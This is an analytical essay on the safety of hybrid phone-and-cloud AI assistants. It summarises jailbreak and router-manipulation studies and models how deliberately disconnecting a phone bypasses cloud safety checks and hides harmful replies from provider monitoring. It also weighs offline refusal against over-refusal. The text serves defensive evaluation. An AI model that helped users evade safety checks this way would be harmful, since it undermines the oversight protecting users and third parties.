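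The same study shows why small tests of compression mislead. Even 8-bit copies, which are nearly indistinguishable from the originals in quality, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and left the overall rate about the same. Huang and colleagues saw at most one changed answer out of ten in any model, which is about what one would expect from compression that did no harm.

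Wang and colleagues found that compression made Qwen2.5 models slightly more resistant to jailbreaks. AWQ helped the most, although it was one of the two compression methods that did badly in Kadadekar's study. The results may differ partly because Kadadekar measured refusals of plain harmful requests, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over twelve methods, most of them jailbreaks. Compression may make a model less likely to refuse a plain request and also less able to follow an elaborate attack.

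*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds it just as divided. Results were mixed for compressing a model after training, and they varied more among small models than large ones. Safety tended to get worse when developers built the rounding into the training itself, which is the method Huang and colleagues recommend as a protection. Until researchers resolve the disagreement, a developer has to run safety tests on the exact copy that will go on the phone, not just on the original model.

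### Apple's built-in model

Open models usually come without the filters that a phone maker can add. In June 2025, the security company CyCraft tested Apple's on-device model together with its guardrails on a pre-release version of macOS. CyCraft's *A First Look* gives the combination an average score of 99.5% on 2,280 jailbreak prompts, where 100% means complete resistance. The guardrails stopped most attempts before the model produced a reply. On the same prompts, Llama-3.2-3B scored 92.9% and GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that OpenAI runs in the cloud, scored 95.7%. An on-device model with guardrails can therefore do better than a cloud model on a test like this, at least when the cloud model is small.

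Apple's model did less well against an attacker that adapted. In 50 separate runs, CyCraft had another language model revise its prompts based on the replies from Apple's model. In 13 runs (26%), the reply contained technical detail that an attacker might find useful, though CyCraft didn't consider them overtly harmful. CyCraft identified these replies by hand, so the 26% isn't directly comparable with the 99.5%. But the runs do show that testing a fixed list of prompts reveals little about how the model handles a persistent user. Someone with a disconnected phone can keep rewording a request for as long as they like, and no server will detect the failed attempts.

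The attack in RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* succeeded in 76 of 100 trials before Apple hardened its protections. Both that attack and CyCraft's test predate Apple's current on-device models, so neither result should be treated as a test of those models.

### How useful a harmful reply is

An attack success rate normally counts a vague harmful reply the same as a detailed one. The difference matters a lot for small models, because many of them answer questions poorly, including harmful ones.

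Wang and colleagues measured this only in the replies their classifier had marked as harmful. In most of the less resistant model families, more than 40% of the three-word sequences in those replies were repeats. The figure was about 80% for Dolly, an early open model, and below 5% for the two larger models. When the researchers asked one version of TinyLlama how to hurt people, it repeated a few generic phrases and gave none of the specifics an attacker would want, but the classifier still counted the reply as a success.

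Limited ability also makes some attacks fail earlier. One multi-step jailbreak succeeded less than 10% of the time on the MobiLlama models, although they readily answered direct questions. Wang and colleagues found that such models tend to lose track of the attacker's goal and give irrelevant replies. The low rate therefore reflects limited ability and would probably rise if the models improved.

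Better small models offer less of this accidental protection. The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models gave harmful replies that were readable and lacked the heavy repetition of the weakest models. Across the study, models with higher MMLU scores were much better at refusing direct requests but more vulnerable to some of the elaborate attacks. Upgrading the on-device model may therefore reduce casual misuse but give a skilled attacker a more capable assistant.

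Repetition and readability are also imperfect measures of usefulness, because instructions can be fluent but wrong, or clumsy but still contain the one fact an attacker lacked. *JailMeter* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a jailbreak succeeds only if the reply reflects the malicious intent and completely answers the original question. That would exclude TinyLlama's generic phrases. A complete answer can still be incorrect, so checking whether the instructions would work requires an expert or a safe practical test.

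A small model's limited ability prevents some kinds of misuse better than others. A scam email needs little more than fluent, persuasive writing, which a model with 3 billion parameters can produce. In the study by Wang and colleagues, about half the replies to questions about fraud were harmful, averaged over all models and methods. Making a dangerous chemical requires accurate technical detail over many steps, and a small model is more likely than a large one to get at least one step wrong. The model on the device is easier to attack but less capable, so someone who wanted that kind of help would gain more from a successful attack on a leading cloud model, if the finding in the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) holds for the task.

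### How often sincere advice is wrong

A low attack success rate is very weak evidence that a model gives sincere users good advice, because attack tests use different requests and look for different failures. Someone who asks whether to take a sleeping pill after a few drinks has no harmful purpose. If the model replies that one pill should be fine, the user may die, but the reply doesn't count as a successful attack, so a model could make this mistake every time and still have an attack success rate of zero.

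The health questions in the study by Wang and colleagues had the lowest attack success rate of all 14 categories, about 18% on average. This result is easy to misread because the classifier tested for replies that break AI companies' usage policies, and nobody checked whether the other replies were medically accurate. The category also contained only five questions.

A small model's limited ability makes it less useful to malicious users but more dangerous to sincere ones. A weapon probably won't work if the model gets a step wrong in the instructions, but if it gets a dose wrong for someone who trusts it, the error itself does the harm. A developer who is less worried about attackers because the model is less capable should be more worried about everyone else.

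The MMLU scores from Huang and colleagues roughly indicate how large the problem might be. Before compression, the six models answered between 48% and 69% of the questions correctly, and compression lowered most of their scores by 1 to 4 percentage points. They give a score of 89% for GPT-4, a cloud model from 2023. The small models therefore made roughly three to five times as many errors as GPT-4, which is itself long out of date.

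Those scores are not clearly related to how often a model refuses malicious prompts. Phi-3.5-mini had the highest MMLU score of the six and refused by far the fewest malicious prompts. Gemma-4-E2B refused nine out of ten but had the lowest MMLU score, and after compression it got more than half of the questions wrong. A developer who chose an on-device model by its refusals alone might pick Gemma-4-E2B, which could leave a user with an urgent question about medicines worse off.

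MMLU is only a proxy for the quality of a model's advice. Its questions range from the humanities to engineering, and most have nothing to do with safety. It also gives the model four answers to choose from, which a user doesn't. In conversation, a model can say it isn't sure or tell the user to call a doctor, and either may be the safest reply even when the model doesn't know the answer. It can also state something false with complete confidence, but a multiple-choice score counts that the same as any other wrong answer.

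A better test would ask the on-device model and the cloud model the same high-stakes questions, worded as real users would word them. Doctors or other specialists would judge the answers and count dangerous errors separately from harmless omissions. The questions would need to leave out important facts, because a worried person may not mention how much they drank or which pills they have.

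## What deliberate disconnection does to the system's safety

A weak local model does little damage in a hybrid product if the trigger sends harmful requests to the cloud and the cloud model handles them safely. Disconnection makes the cloud model unavailable, so how much safety is lost depends on the trigger and the cloud model as well as the local model. A short formula can estimate this loss, but direct tests are lacking, so its inputs come from experiments on routers and cascades that ran mostly on servers.

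The closest direct test was too small to establish how well a trigger works. Dahshan and colleagues sent 50 queries through their prototype, only ten of them safety prompts. About 28% of the 50 went to the cloud because they were either hard or sensitive.

### Harmful replies under each policy

The model needs four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- *r* is the share of harmful requests that the trigger flags.
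- *c* is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply from the cloud.
- *m* is the same share for the local model.
- *d* is the same share for reduced answers.

Online, the cloud handles the flagged requests, which contribute *rc* harmful replies, and the local model handles the rest, which contribute (1 − *r*)*m*. Going offline changes only how the flagged requests are handled.

| Situation | Share of harmful requests that draw a harmful reply |
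|---|---|
| Online | *rc* + (1 − *r*)*m* |
| Offline, the local model answers everything | *rm* + (1 − *r*)*m* = *m* |
| Offline, the product refuses flagged requests | (1 − *r*)*m* |
| Offline, the product gives reduced answers to flagged requests | *rd* + (1 − *r*)*m* |

If the local model answers everything, disconnecting raises the rate by *r*(*m* − *c*). If the trigger catches no harmful requests, disconnecting doesn't change the rate, because those requests never reached the cloud. A better trigger makes the product safer online but leaves the offline rate at *m*, so the gap grows. Refusing flagged requests while offline gives a lower rate than staying online, because the cloud model sometimes gives harmful replies. Giving reduced answers offline is as safe as staying online only if *d* is no higher than *c*.

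Realistic values for *c* and *m* come from an experiment on cloud routers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, sent 250 harmful prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that they ran on their own server. The prompts were 50 harmful questions, each asked directly and in four jailbroken versions. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. Suppose that a trigger flags 80% of harmful requests, which is an invented figure. The rates are then:

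- Online: 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 23.5%
- Offline, answering everything: 76%
- Offline, refusing flagged requests: 0.2 × 0.76 = 15.2%

Disconnecting would more than triple the rate if the product answered everything, and would cut it by about a third if the product refused what it flagged. These figures are only illustrative. Both models are old, and Mixtral is far too large for a phone. Most of the prompts were jailbreaks, so the rates would probably be lower for people who simply type a harmful question. GPT-4o had no separate guard model in this test, so a real cloud service might do better.

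The next table changes one number at a time. The last column is based on another invented figure, that 20% of reduced answers to harmful requests are harmful.

| Case | Online | Offline, answers everything | Offline, refuses flagged | Offline, reduced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 23.5% | 76% | 15.2% | 31.2% |
| Safer cloud (*c* = 1%) | 16.0% | 76% | 15.2% | 31.2% |
| Safer local model (*m* = 30%) | 14.3% | 30% | 6.0% | 22.0% |
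| Better trigger (*r* = 95%) | 13.7% | 76% | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Very poor trigger (*r* = 4%) | 73.4% | 76% | 73.0% | 73.8% |

Of these changes, only making the local model safer helps when the product answers everything offline. If the trigger is very poor, the choice of policy makes little difference.

A 4% trigger rate is plausible. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers with 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a widely used test set. Three open routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to the stronger model, and two commercial routers from Amazon sent 10% and 69%, compared with 50% for a router that chose at random. All five are designed to balance quality against cost, not to detect danger. If a hybrid product relies on this kind of router for safety, its protection may be almost as weak online as offline.

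### When the trigger and the local model miss the same requests

The formula assumes that the local model complies equally often with flagged and unflagged requests. If it doesn't, *m* splits into two rates, *f* for flagged requests and *u* for unflagged ones. The online rate becomes *rc* + (1 − *r*)*u*, and the rate when the product refuses flagged requests becomes (1 − *r*)*u*. When the local model handles every request, the rate is *rf* + (1 − *r*)*u*, which is still *m*, the model's average over all harmful requests.

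If the average stays at 76% but the local model complies with every request the trigger misses, *u* is 100% and *f* is 70%. The online rate rises from 23.5% to 28.3%, and the rate under refusal rises from 15.2% to 20%. If the local model complies with only 40% of the missed requests, *f* is 85%, the online rate falls to 16.3%, and the rate under refusal falls to 8%. The rate under refusal cannot exceed 20% in this example, because the trigger misses only 20% of the requests.

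An error in either direction is plausible. A disguised request may get past both the trigger and the model, particularly if the developer trained them on similar data. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which two language models from different companies usually gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. But *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a prompt that gets past a filter still has to draw a harmful reply. A disguise elaborate enough to get past the trigger may also confuse a small model, as some multi-step jailbreaks did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

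Both *r* and *m* also vary with the kind of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) scored guard models on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On rules for Instagram content, the models averaged 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting someone's identity. The guard models generally missed harmful content more often than they flagged harmless content, so a developer should expect a low *r* in the categories where they score poorly.

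The models that answer have similar gaps. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares request categories that were rare in a model's safety training with ones that were common. After a standard training method, three models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of requests in the rare categories and 16.5% in the common ones. A different training schedule cut the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, but the rate was still higher for the rare categories.

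An attacker usually wants one particular kind of help, so the average success rate across categories may not describe their chances. If the trigger flags only 30% of requests in a neglected category and the local model complies with 90% of the rest, then refusing every flagged request still lets 63% of that category succeed, while the same product's average could be 15%.

### The cost to harmless requests

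Refusal looks best in the worked example because the example counts only harmful requests. Suppose offline users send 1,000 harmful requests and 99,000 harmless ones, and the trigger wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The product would then refuse 800 harmful requests and 1,980 harmless ones, so about 71% of its refusals would be mistakes.

The same false alarms do little harm online, where a flagged request goes to a stronger model and the user probably gets a better answer. They add some delay, a little expense and some loss of privacy. A developer setting the trigger's threshold for online use can therefore choose one that flags requests readily. If the assistant refuses flagged requests when offline, every false alarm leaves a user without an answer.

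In this example, refusing instead of answering prevents 608 harmful replies, but the product also refuses 1,980 harmless requests, or about three for each harmful reply prevented. The ratio depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If only 100 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the product would refuse 1,998 harmless requests to prevent about 61 harmful replies, or about 33 for each one.

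A developer could use a stricter threshold offline so the trigger flags fewer requests. Suppose this reduces false alarms to 0.5% but also reduces the share of harmful requests it catches to 60%. With 1,000 harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests fall from 1,980 to 495, and harmful replies double from 152 to 304. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the harmful replies could lead to, which these counts don't measure.

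### Why an average over all users hides the risk

The offline policy has little effect on the overall rate of harmful replies if few devices are offline and harmful requests are no more likely than others to come from them. Suppose that 2% of requests come from disconnected devices and the local model answers all of them. The overall rate of harmful replies is then 0.98 × 23.5% + 0.02 × 76%, or 24.6%, which is about one point higher than if everybody were online.

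The calculation fails when attackers can choose to disconnect. The rate is 49.8% if half of the harmful requests come from people who have switched the network off, and 76% if all of them do. Ordinary users' connections are the same in both cases, so a study of how often customers lose signal would not show the difference.

Disconnection could even make the product look safer in the provider's records. With 1,000 harmful requests, all online, the product gives 235 harmful replies. If half of the attackers then disconnect, the true number rises to 498, but only 118 of those replies come from online devices. A provider that monitors only connected devices would see harmful replies fall by half.

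The success rate for single requests also understates what a persistent person can get, especially offline, where no server can intervene. In the worked example, 15.2% of harmful requests succeed under a policy of refusal. If each rewording had an independent 15.2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 39% after three attempts and 81% after ten. Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, so those figures are probably too high.

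### Experiments that force requests to the weaker model

Attackers can already push a connected system towards its weaker model by adding text that misleads the router. Zhang and colleagues measured how this affected harmful replies, using four open routers and the same 250 prompts. They set each router to send half the prompts to GPT-4o and half to Mixtral. The table gives the result for the attack that worked best on each router, alongside the mixture formula's prediction.

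| Router | Harmful replies, no attack | Share reaching Mixtral under attack | Harmful replies under attack | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (BERT) | 45.2% | 61.4% | 52.4% | 50.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 96.2% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Similarity to past queries | 45.2% | 72.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| Small language model | 40.4% | 67.0% | 50.8% | 54.4% |

The formula comes within four points of every result, which gives some support for treating *m* as constant. That support is limited because these routers choose between models based on which would answer better, whereas a trigger that detects danger may leave the local model with a more unusual set of requests.

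The attacks' results varied a great deal. Against the small language model, two of the three methods slightly reduced the share of prompts that reached Mixtral. Deliberate disconnection is more reliable than any of them because it sends every request to the local model, whatever the router, and needs no specially written text. With these two models, the result would be 76% in all four rows if the product answered every request.

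Defences against misleading text can't prevent deliberate disconnection, because a user who disconnects adds no such text to the request. Zhang and colleagues also built a filter that recognises the added text, and it caught nearly all of it in about nine milliseconds per request. They tested it mainly on attempts to run up costs by sending simple questions to the expensive model. When attackers could study the filter's internal workings, between 26% and 32% of their attempts still succeeded.

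In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) explained more generally why a cascade can be weaker than its best model. They compared the cascade's errors with those the strongest model would make if it answered every request. The two differ only on requests that stop at an earlier model. With two models, the cascade's extra error rate is therefore the share of requests that the small model answers, multiplied by the difference between the two models' error rates on those requests.

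The derivation is about wrong answers, but it applies equally to harmful replies. In the worked example, the local model handles 20% of harmful requests while the system is online, and its rate of harmful replies is 65.6 percentage points higher than the cloud model's. The cascade's rate is therefore 13.1 points higher than that of the cloud model alone, even without an attack on the routing.

Sun and colleagues identify two ways for an attacker to widen the gap. One is a "routing shift", which increases the share of requests that stop at the weaker model. The other is to increase the difference between the models on those requests. If the product answers everything while offline, deliberate disconnection is the most extreme routing shift possible, because it raises the local model's share from 20% to 100% and the gap from 13.1 points to 65.6. An attacker who also finds a jailbreak that works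 better on the small model can widen the gap in both ways.

The argument that disconnection weakens safety assumes that the cloud model handles the requests in question at least as safely as the on-device model. That is usually true, but in CyCraft's test of Apple's guardrails, an on-device system resisted a fixed list of jailbreaks better than a small cloud model did. If the on-device rate of harmful replies, *m*, is lower than the cloud rate, *c*, disconnection makes harmful replies less common.

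*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026) studies cascades that send each task to either a cheap model or a safer one, depending on the predicted risk. It uses records from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which software agents carry out tasks while reading material that contains hidden instructions meant to divert them. The paper assumes an attacker who can force some or all of the tasks onto the cheap model.

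When the attacker could keep every task on the cheap model, no qualifying cascade was left at the two strictest limits on harm. Bhatti and Vaddina explain that this is true by definition, because they counted only systems that sometimes escalate, and a cascade that never escalates is just the cheap model. It is more informative to measure how much harm the cheap model does when it handles everything.

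Researchers tested what happens when an attacker forces every task onto the cheap model in a cascade, so that none escalate to a supposedly safer one. They used 13 cascades that had done well without an attacker. Twelve were variations built on one cheap model that its developers had trained to resist hidden instructions. When that model handled every task, its rate of harm was zero and it still completed 78% to 79% of the tasks. Escalation had slightly increased harm in these cascades because the supposedly safer model did worse on the tasks it received. In the thirteenth cascade, forcing every task onto the cheap model raised the rate of harm from 0.3% to 5.9% and cut completed tasks from 71% to 30%. The harm an attacker can cause this way depends on the cheap model, so a hybrid product with a very safe on-device model might lose almost no safety offline.

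Bhatti and Vaddina assumed that an attacker could control routing and did not carry out an attack. The figure of zero covers four of the five portions of the data, and the cheap model failed six times in the fifth. The complete records covered only one type of attack, against which the best model already failed just 0.2% of the time, so a cascade could improve little on it. Nothing in the study ran on a phone or involved a lost connection.

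### How to test the local path

Because anyone can disconnect, a test should send every harmful request down the local path and report how often the requests succeed, without weighting the result by how often customers are offline. This gives the success rate that an attacker who disconnects can expect. The tester should use the finished product on a real device, with the compressed model and all the local filters, and with the network off. If blocking a server or using up a quota makes the product behave differently, the tester should repeat the run under those conditions.

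The tester should then send the same requests through the product online, compare the two replies to each request, and record whether the trigger flagged it. The tester can then calculate the local model's rate separately for flagged and unflagged requests, without assuming that *m* is constant. Running the local model on the flagged requests, even in a product that normally refuses them, would also show how much of the protection depends on the refusal.

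A trigger can perform much better on familiar kinds of harm than on new ones, so the test should include whole categories that the developer did not use to train the trigger or set its threshold. If the developer used examples of fraud, malware and self-harm, for instance, the test might cover weapons and stalking. Repeating the process with different categories left out would show which gaps matter most.

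Bhatti and Vaddina used 44 models' replies to 393 harmful requests, in seven categories, to train and test a classifier that predicts from a request which models will reply harmfully. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.65 when whole categories were new.

Performance doesn't always drop on unseen topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that, in three of four cases, did about as well on unseen topics as it did after training on them. A developer can't know in advance whether performance will drop, and the new categories take little effort to include.

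The choice of comparison needs the same care when a developer tests whether a cascade is safer than using one model for everything. Picking the best single model after seeing the test results gives that model an unfair advantage. In the same data, with two models to choose from, this hindsight lowered that model's measured rate of harm by 0.3 points when the categories were familiar and 4.5 points when they were new. The effect was large in only one of the seven datasets that Bhatti and Vaddina examined, but a developer can avoid it by choosing the comparison model before the test.

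The test also needs harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, and should report over-refusal next to the rate of harmful replies. Otherwise, a product that refuses everything offline would get a perfect score. Among the 44 models, the least harmful refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. The over-refusal rate should include refusals by both the trigger and the local model. If the trigger wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the model refuses 5% of the rest, the product refuses 6.9% of harmless requests.

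Automatic graders can distort both figures. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the grading model refused to judge 240 replies, and a second grader found 167 of them harmful. Counting those 240 replies as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defence. Testers should send ungraded replies to another grader or a person, and have people check a sample of the rest.

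The number of different questions limits the precision of the result. With 250 independent requests, a measured rate of 76% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Asking 50 questions in five versions each also produces 250 requests, but the result is less precise because a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. The margin is wider within a single category, where a developer may have only a few dozen questions to support a claim that the local path is safe.

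## Letting the local model answer

The simplest offline policy is to fail open, meaning the on-device model answers flagged requests like any others, with no warning that a check is missing. A developer can adopt this policy without deciding to, for example by choosing Firebase's "prefer in-cloud" mode. This policy produced the highest rate of harmful replies in the calculations above, so the case for it depends on what users gain and on how little a bypass adds to what an attacker could already do. The evidence comes from makers' announcements, one design for a hybrid system, one experiment on a phone, and tests of antivirus software, an older technology that also splits its checks between device and cloud. None of it measures what happens to users when an assistant follows this policy.

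### What users gain

Designers of hybrid systems tend to present offline operation as a strength. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Super Agent System with Hybrid AI Routers*, describe an assistant for phones and robots that does most of its work on the device and uses the cloud for harder tasks. They say running independently offline gives it "robustness and continuity", and note that ChatGPT and DeepSeek are prone to outages lasting several hours. Their paper is a blueprint and doesn't test the offline mode. In July 2026 Google promoted its Pixel 10 phones similarly, with a model that can chat "even at 30,000 feet", identify plants in photos and plan trips without a connection. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, adds that this could help people who work where the connection is unreliable.

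A product could refuse every request flagged as dangerous and still offer most of these uses, since requests for trip planning and transcription are rarely flagged. Some flagged requests are false alarms, but others are risky questions that people are especially likely to have when they have no phone signal. A hiker who uses the phone to identify a berry may well ask next whether it is safe to eat. A correct answer would be valuable, but a confident wrong one could kill the hiker, who can't check it online.

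The phone may also fail to give the answers that this policy is meant to keep available. *HybridInfer* (Koul, September 2026) tested a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B on a Samsung Galaxy S25+. The app crashed after about 4 to 12 consecutive questions. Koul then restarted the app before each question and let the phone cool in between. The phone now answered short and medium questions in roughly 8 to 55 seconds each, but 22 of 40 attempts at long ones still hadn't finished after four minutes. A "long" question had at least 50 words or so. A frightened person who lists what they took, how much and when could easily write that many.

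Heat was only part of the cause, since the same faults occurred when the phone was cool, and the crash logs pointed to the software that runs the model on the phone's graphics chip. Koul tested only one phone model and one runtime, MLC-LLM, so the crash rate may not apply to the built-in models from Apple and Google, which run on those companies' own software. Still, the result shows that a model stored on the phone may not work when someone needs it. Crashes are also a bigger problem for someone in an emergency, who may not have time to restart the app, than for an attacker, who can restart it and carry on.

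Privacy is a better reason to answer flagged requests in particular. If the assistant refuses until the connection returns, the user has to send the question to a server to get an answer. Someone asking about an abortion, or about how to leave a violent partner, may have switched the network off to avoid sending it.

Koul's experiment also shows how much the case for local answers depends on benefits of this kind. The paper is mainly about a router that learns from rewards whether to use the phone, a nearby computer or the cloud. When the rewards covered only quality, speed and cost, the router learned to send every query away from the phone. It kept some there only after Koul added a bonus for local answers to represent privacy, offline use and the lack of a per-query charge. On the 40 short and medium questions, the phone took 28.5 seconds on average and the cloud took 4.8, and the cloud's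 answers were slightly better. Privacy can justify a slower and somewhat worse answer, but a reduced answer would also keep the question on the phone.

Most disconnected users mean no harm. In the invented example used earlier, innocent flagged requests from offline devices outnumbered malicious ones by about 50 to 1. At that ratio, answering all of them does more good than harm if answering a malicious request does, on average, less than 50 times as much harm as answering an innocent one does good. That seems plausible for a clumsy scam email, but it is not plausible for help with a working weapon.

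The same calculation can favor not answering even when there are no attackers. If the on-device model's advice on medicines is wrong often enough, its answers to innocent users do more harm than good on average, and having more of those users increases the total harm. Users' good intentions are therefore not enough to justify answering. The result also depends on how good the answers are and how much a malicious user gains from them.

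### What an attacker could get anyway

Anyone can download an open model and run it without a connection. If going offline to avoid the cloud checks only gives an attacker access to a local model of similar ability, the attacker gains almost nothing new, and refusing to answer offline would mostly burden honest users.

This has become a strong argument because running such a model no longer takes any skill. Android Authority's *Google Gemma 4 in your pocket* (2026) reports that Google's AI Edge Gallery app, which runs the open model Gemma 4 entirely on the phone, reached both main app stores in April. Users no longer need a developer account or a manual installation. Willison's *Google AI Edge Gallery* (2026) describes the smaller version of the model as "genuinely useful" on an iPhone and gives its size as 2.54 gigabytes, about a seven-minute download at 50 megabits per second. Pandey's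 *Google's new Mac app keeps your AI chats off the internet* (2026) reports that the app came to Mac computers in June. Google says the Mac app can run a 12-billion-parameter version that writes and executes code.

The built-in model may even be similar to one that anyone can download. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, says that Gemma 4 is the base for Gemini Nano 4, the new version of the model built into Android. Gemma 4 has an open licence, so anyone may modify it. An attacker who disconnects a phone to reach Gemini Nano 4 gets a model similar to the one they could have downloaded, plus any protections Google has added. The downloaded copy lacks those protections, and the attacker can retrain it to refuse less, or start instead with one of the more compliant open models that Wang and colleagues tested.

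People who plan their misuse gain little from the bypass, because they can use an open model instead. A fraudster needs to download one only once and can then use it for years. Someone who wants technical help with a weapon gains even less, because a computer can run open models that are too large for any phone. That would change if a company put a model on its phones that was clearly better than every open model an attacker could run, but this is unlikely soon because phones have too little memory.

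If harmful replies from the on-device model add nothing to an attacker's options offline, they add nothing online either. Developers who accept this argument would have little reason to escalate malicious requests, except to let the provider notice and ban the account. Escalation would still help sincere users, who get better advice from the stronger model. Developers should therefore judge the offline policy mainly by its effect on sincere users, and the availability of open models does not help someone who has just received bad advice.

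### People who would never download a model

The argument assumes that a person who couldn't use the built-in assistant would turn to an open model instead. A determined attacker would, but a 13-year-old probably wouldn't, and neither would a suicidal person who types into whatever is already on the phone. Their realistic alternatives are to talk to a person, ask nobody, or ask the assistant again once the cloud safeguards are back. This objection is a judgment about how people are likely to behave and isn't based on studies of children or people in crisis using offline assistants.

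Far more people have a preinstalled model than go looking for one. According to McCullough, Gemini Nano was on more than 140 million devices in April 2026. That figure includes older versions, and Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features* (2026) listed only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4 in late August. A parent who approves every app download can keep AI Edge Gallery off a child's phone, but the approval step doesn't apply to a model that came with the phone.

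A seven-minute download also won't deter a fraudster, but it may give someone acting on impulse time to think again, whereas switching on airplane mode takes a second. Someone who is already on a plane or in a remote valley can't download anything, so the built-in model is their only option.

A downloaded model also starts without any information about the phone's owner. Android Authority noted in April that AI Edge Gallery couldn't check the user's email. Built-in assistants have access to much more. According to 9to5Google's *Pixel 10 debuts the proactive ‘Magic Cue’ and Google Now-like ‘Daily Hub’*, a Pixel 10 feature that runs on Gemini Nano uses information from the owner's Gmail, calendar, notes, messages and screenshots. Apple (2026) says its new Siri uses a search index that works entirely on the device, and MacRumors lists Mail, Calendar and Messages among the apps indexed.

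Switching off the network leaves all of that data in place. Suppose a controlling partner picks up an unlocked phone and asks the assistant who the phone's owner has been meeting, and where. An open model couldn't answer, because it doesn't have the owner's messages. The partner could search them by hand, so the assistant mainly adds speed and the ability to piece together scattered details. The risk varies by product. Some of Siri's features run on Apple's servers and may stop working offline, and the Pixel feature mostly shows suggestions unprompted while the owner is using other apps.

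The last objection concerns responsibility. A company that puts an assistant on every phone it sells invites its customers to trust it. If the assistant gives a teenager dangerous advice about drugs, saying that an open model would have given the same advice is a poor excuse, just as a pharmacy can't justify selling without a prescription by pointing to the black market. The excuse is even weaker for Google, which builds Gemini Nano into Android but also publishes Gemma, and so helped create the alternative.

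One could reply that responsibility should depend on what a company's choice changes, and that a refusal that stops nobody only annoys honest users. That objection is fair in the fraudster's case, but the company's choice does change the outcome for the teenager, so both views of responsibility lead to the same conclusion there. This doesn't settle whether a court would hold the company liable.

The table sets out how far the availability of open models justifies answering each kind of request offline.

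| Kind of request | Would the person get the same help elsewhere? | Does the argument succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned misuse that needs only fluent writing, such as scam emails | Yes, from many open models | Yes |
| Planned misuse that needs expert knowledge | Yes, from open models too large for a phone | Yes, unless the on-device model is better than those |
| Harmful request made on impulse | Only after a delay, and not while offline | Partly |
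| Risky question from a child or a person in crisis | Probably not, because they wouldn't look for a model | No |
| Sincere question about medicine from an adult | Perhaps, but the advice might be just as poor | No, because the error itself does the harm |
| Request that draws on the owner's messages or calendar | No, because a downloaded model lacks the data | No |

### How antivirus software copes offline

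Antivirus makers have faced a similar choice for years. Their software detects many malicious files by itself and looks up others on the maker's servers. When the connection drops, it relies on local detection alone, much as some web browsers load a site even when they can't check whether its certificate is still valid.

Unlike hybrid assistants, antivirus products have been tested on a large scale both with and without the cloud. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2025), the independent laboratory AV-Comparatives had 19 products scan 9,995 recent malicious files, both offline and online. The table shows results for seven of the products and the average for all 19. Its last column is the share of files missed offline divided by the share missed online.

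| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Misses offline compared with online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 67.6% | 95.4% | 7 times as many |
| Quick Heal | 75.6% | 93.2% | 3.6 times |
| McAfee | 87.3% | 99.3% | 18 times |
| Microsoft | 88.4% | 97.9% | 5.5 times |
| Kaspersky | 93.7% | 98.1% | 3.3 times |
| ESET | 98.0% | 98.3% | 1.2 times |
| G Data | 99.1% | 99.1% | The same |
| Average of all 19 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 3.5 times |

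The average detection rate falls by only five points offline, but that means more than three times as many missed files. The differences between products matter more. McAfee had the best detection rate online and the fourth worst offline, so a buyer who saw only the online result couldn't have known how it performed without the cloud. The same could easily be true of AI assistants. G Data lost nothing, so a product doesn't have to become weaker when it disconnects; it depends on how much of the protection the maker puts on the device.

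Makers have a reason to keep some safety checks on a server. AV-Comparatives explains that detection rules kept there are harder for malware authors to study and adapt to. A trigger on the device is likewise easier to study and adapt to than one on a server.

AV-Comparatives suggests that makers of antivirus products that depend heavily on the cloud should warn users when the connection is lost. An assistant that answers offline without mentioning the missing cloud checks doesn't meet even that standard. AV-Comparatives also cautions that false alarms can increase offline, because the antivirus software can't check a suspicious file against the maker's list of safe ones.

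The comparison with antivirus software works best for a sincere user who loses signal and gets weaker protection as a result. It fails when the user disconnects deliberately. A computer's owner normally wants the antivirus software to work, and the malware's author usually can't choose when the computer is offline. With an AI assistant, the person who wants the harmful result may be the user, who can choose to disconnect the phone.

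Antivirus software can also stop or reverse the damage when a file that its scans missed is run. In the 2025 test, the laboratory ran every missed file, this time with the cloud available, and average protection rose to 99.92%. There is no matching figure for offline computers, so the offline detection rates may understate how well those products protect a disconnected machine. An assistant, by contrast, can't undo what a user has learned from reading its reply.

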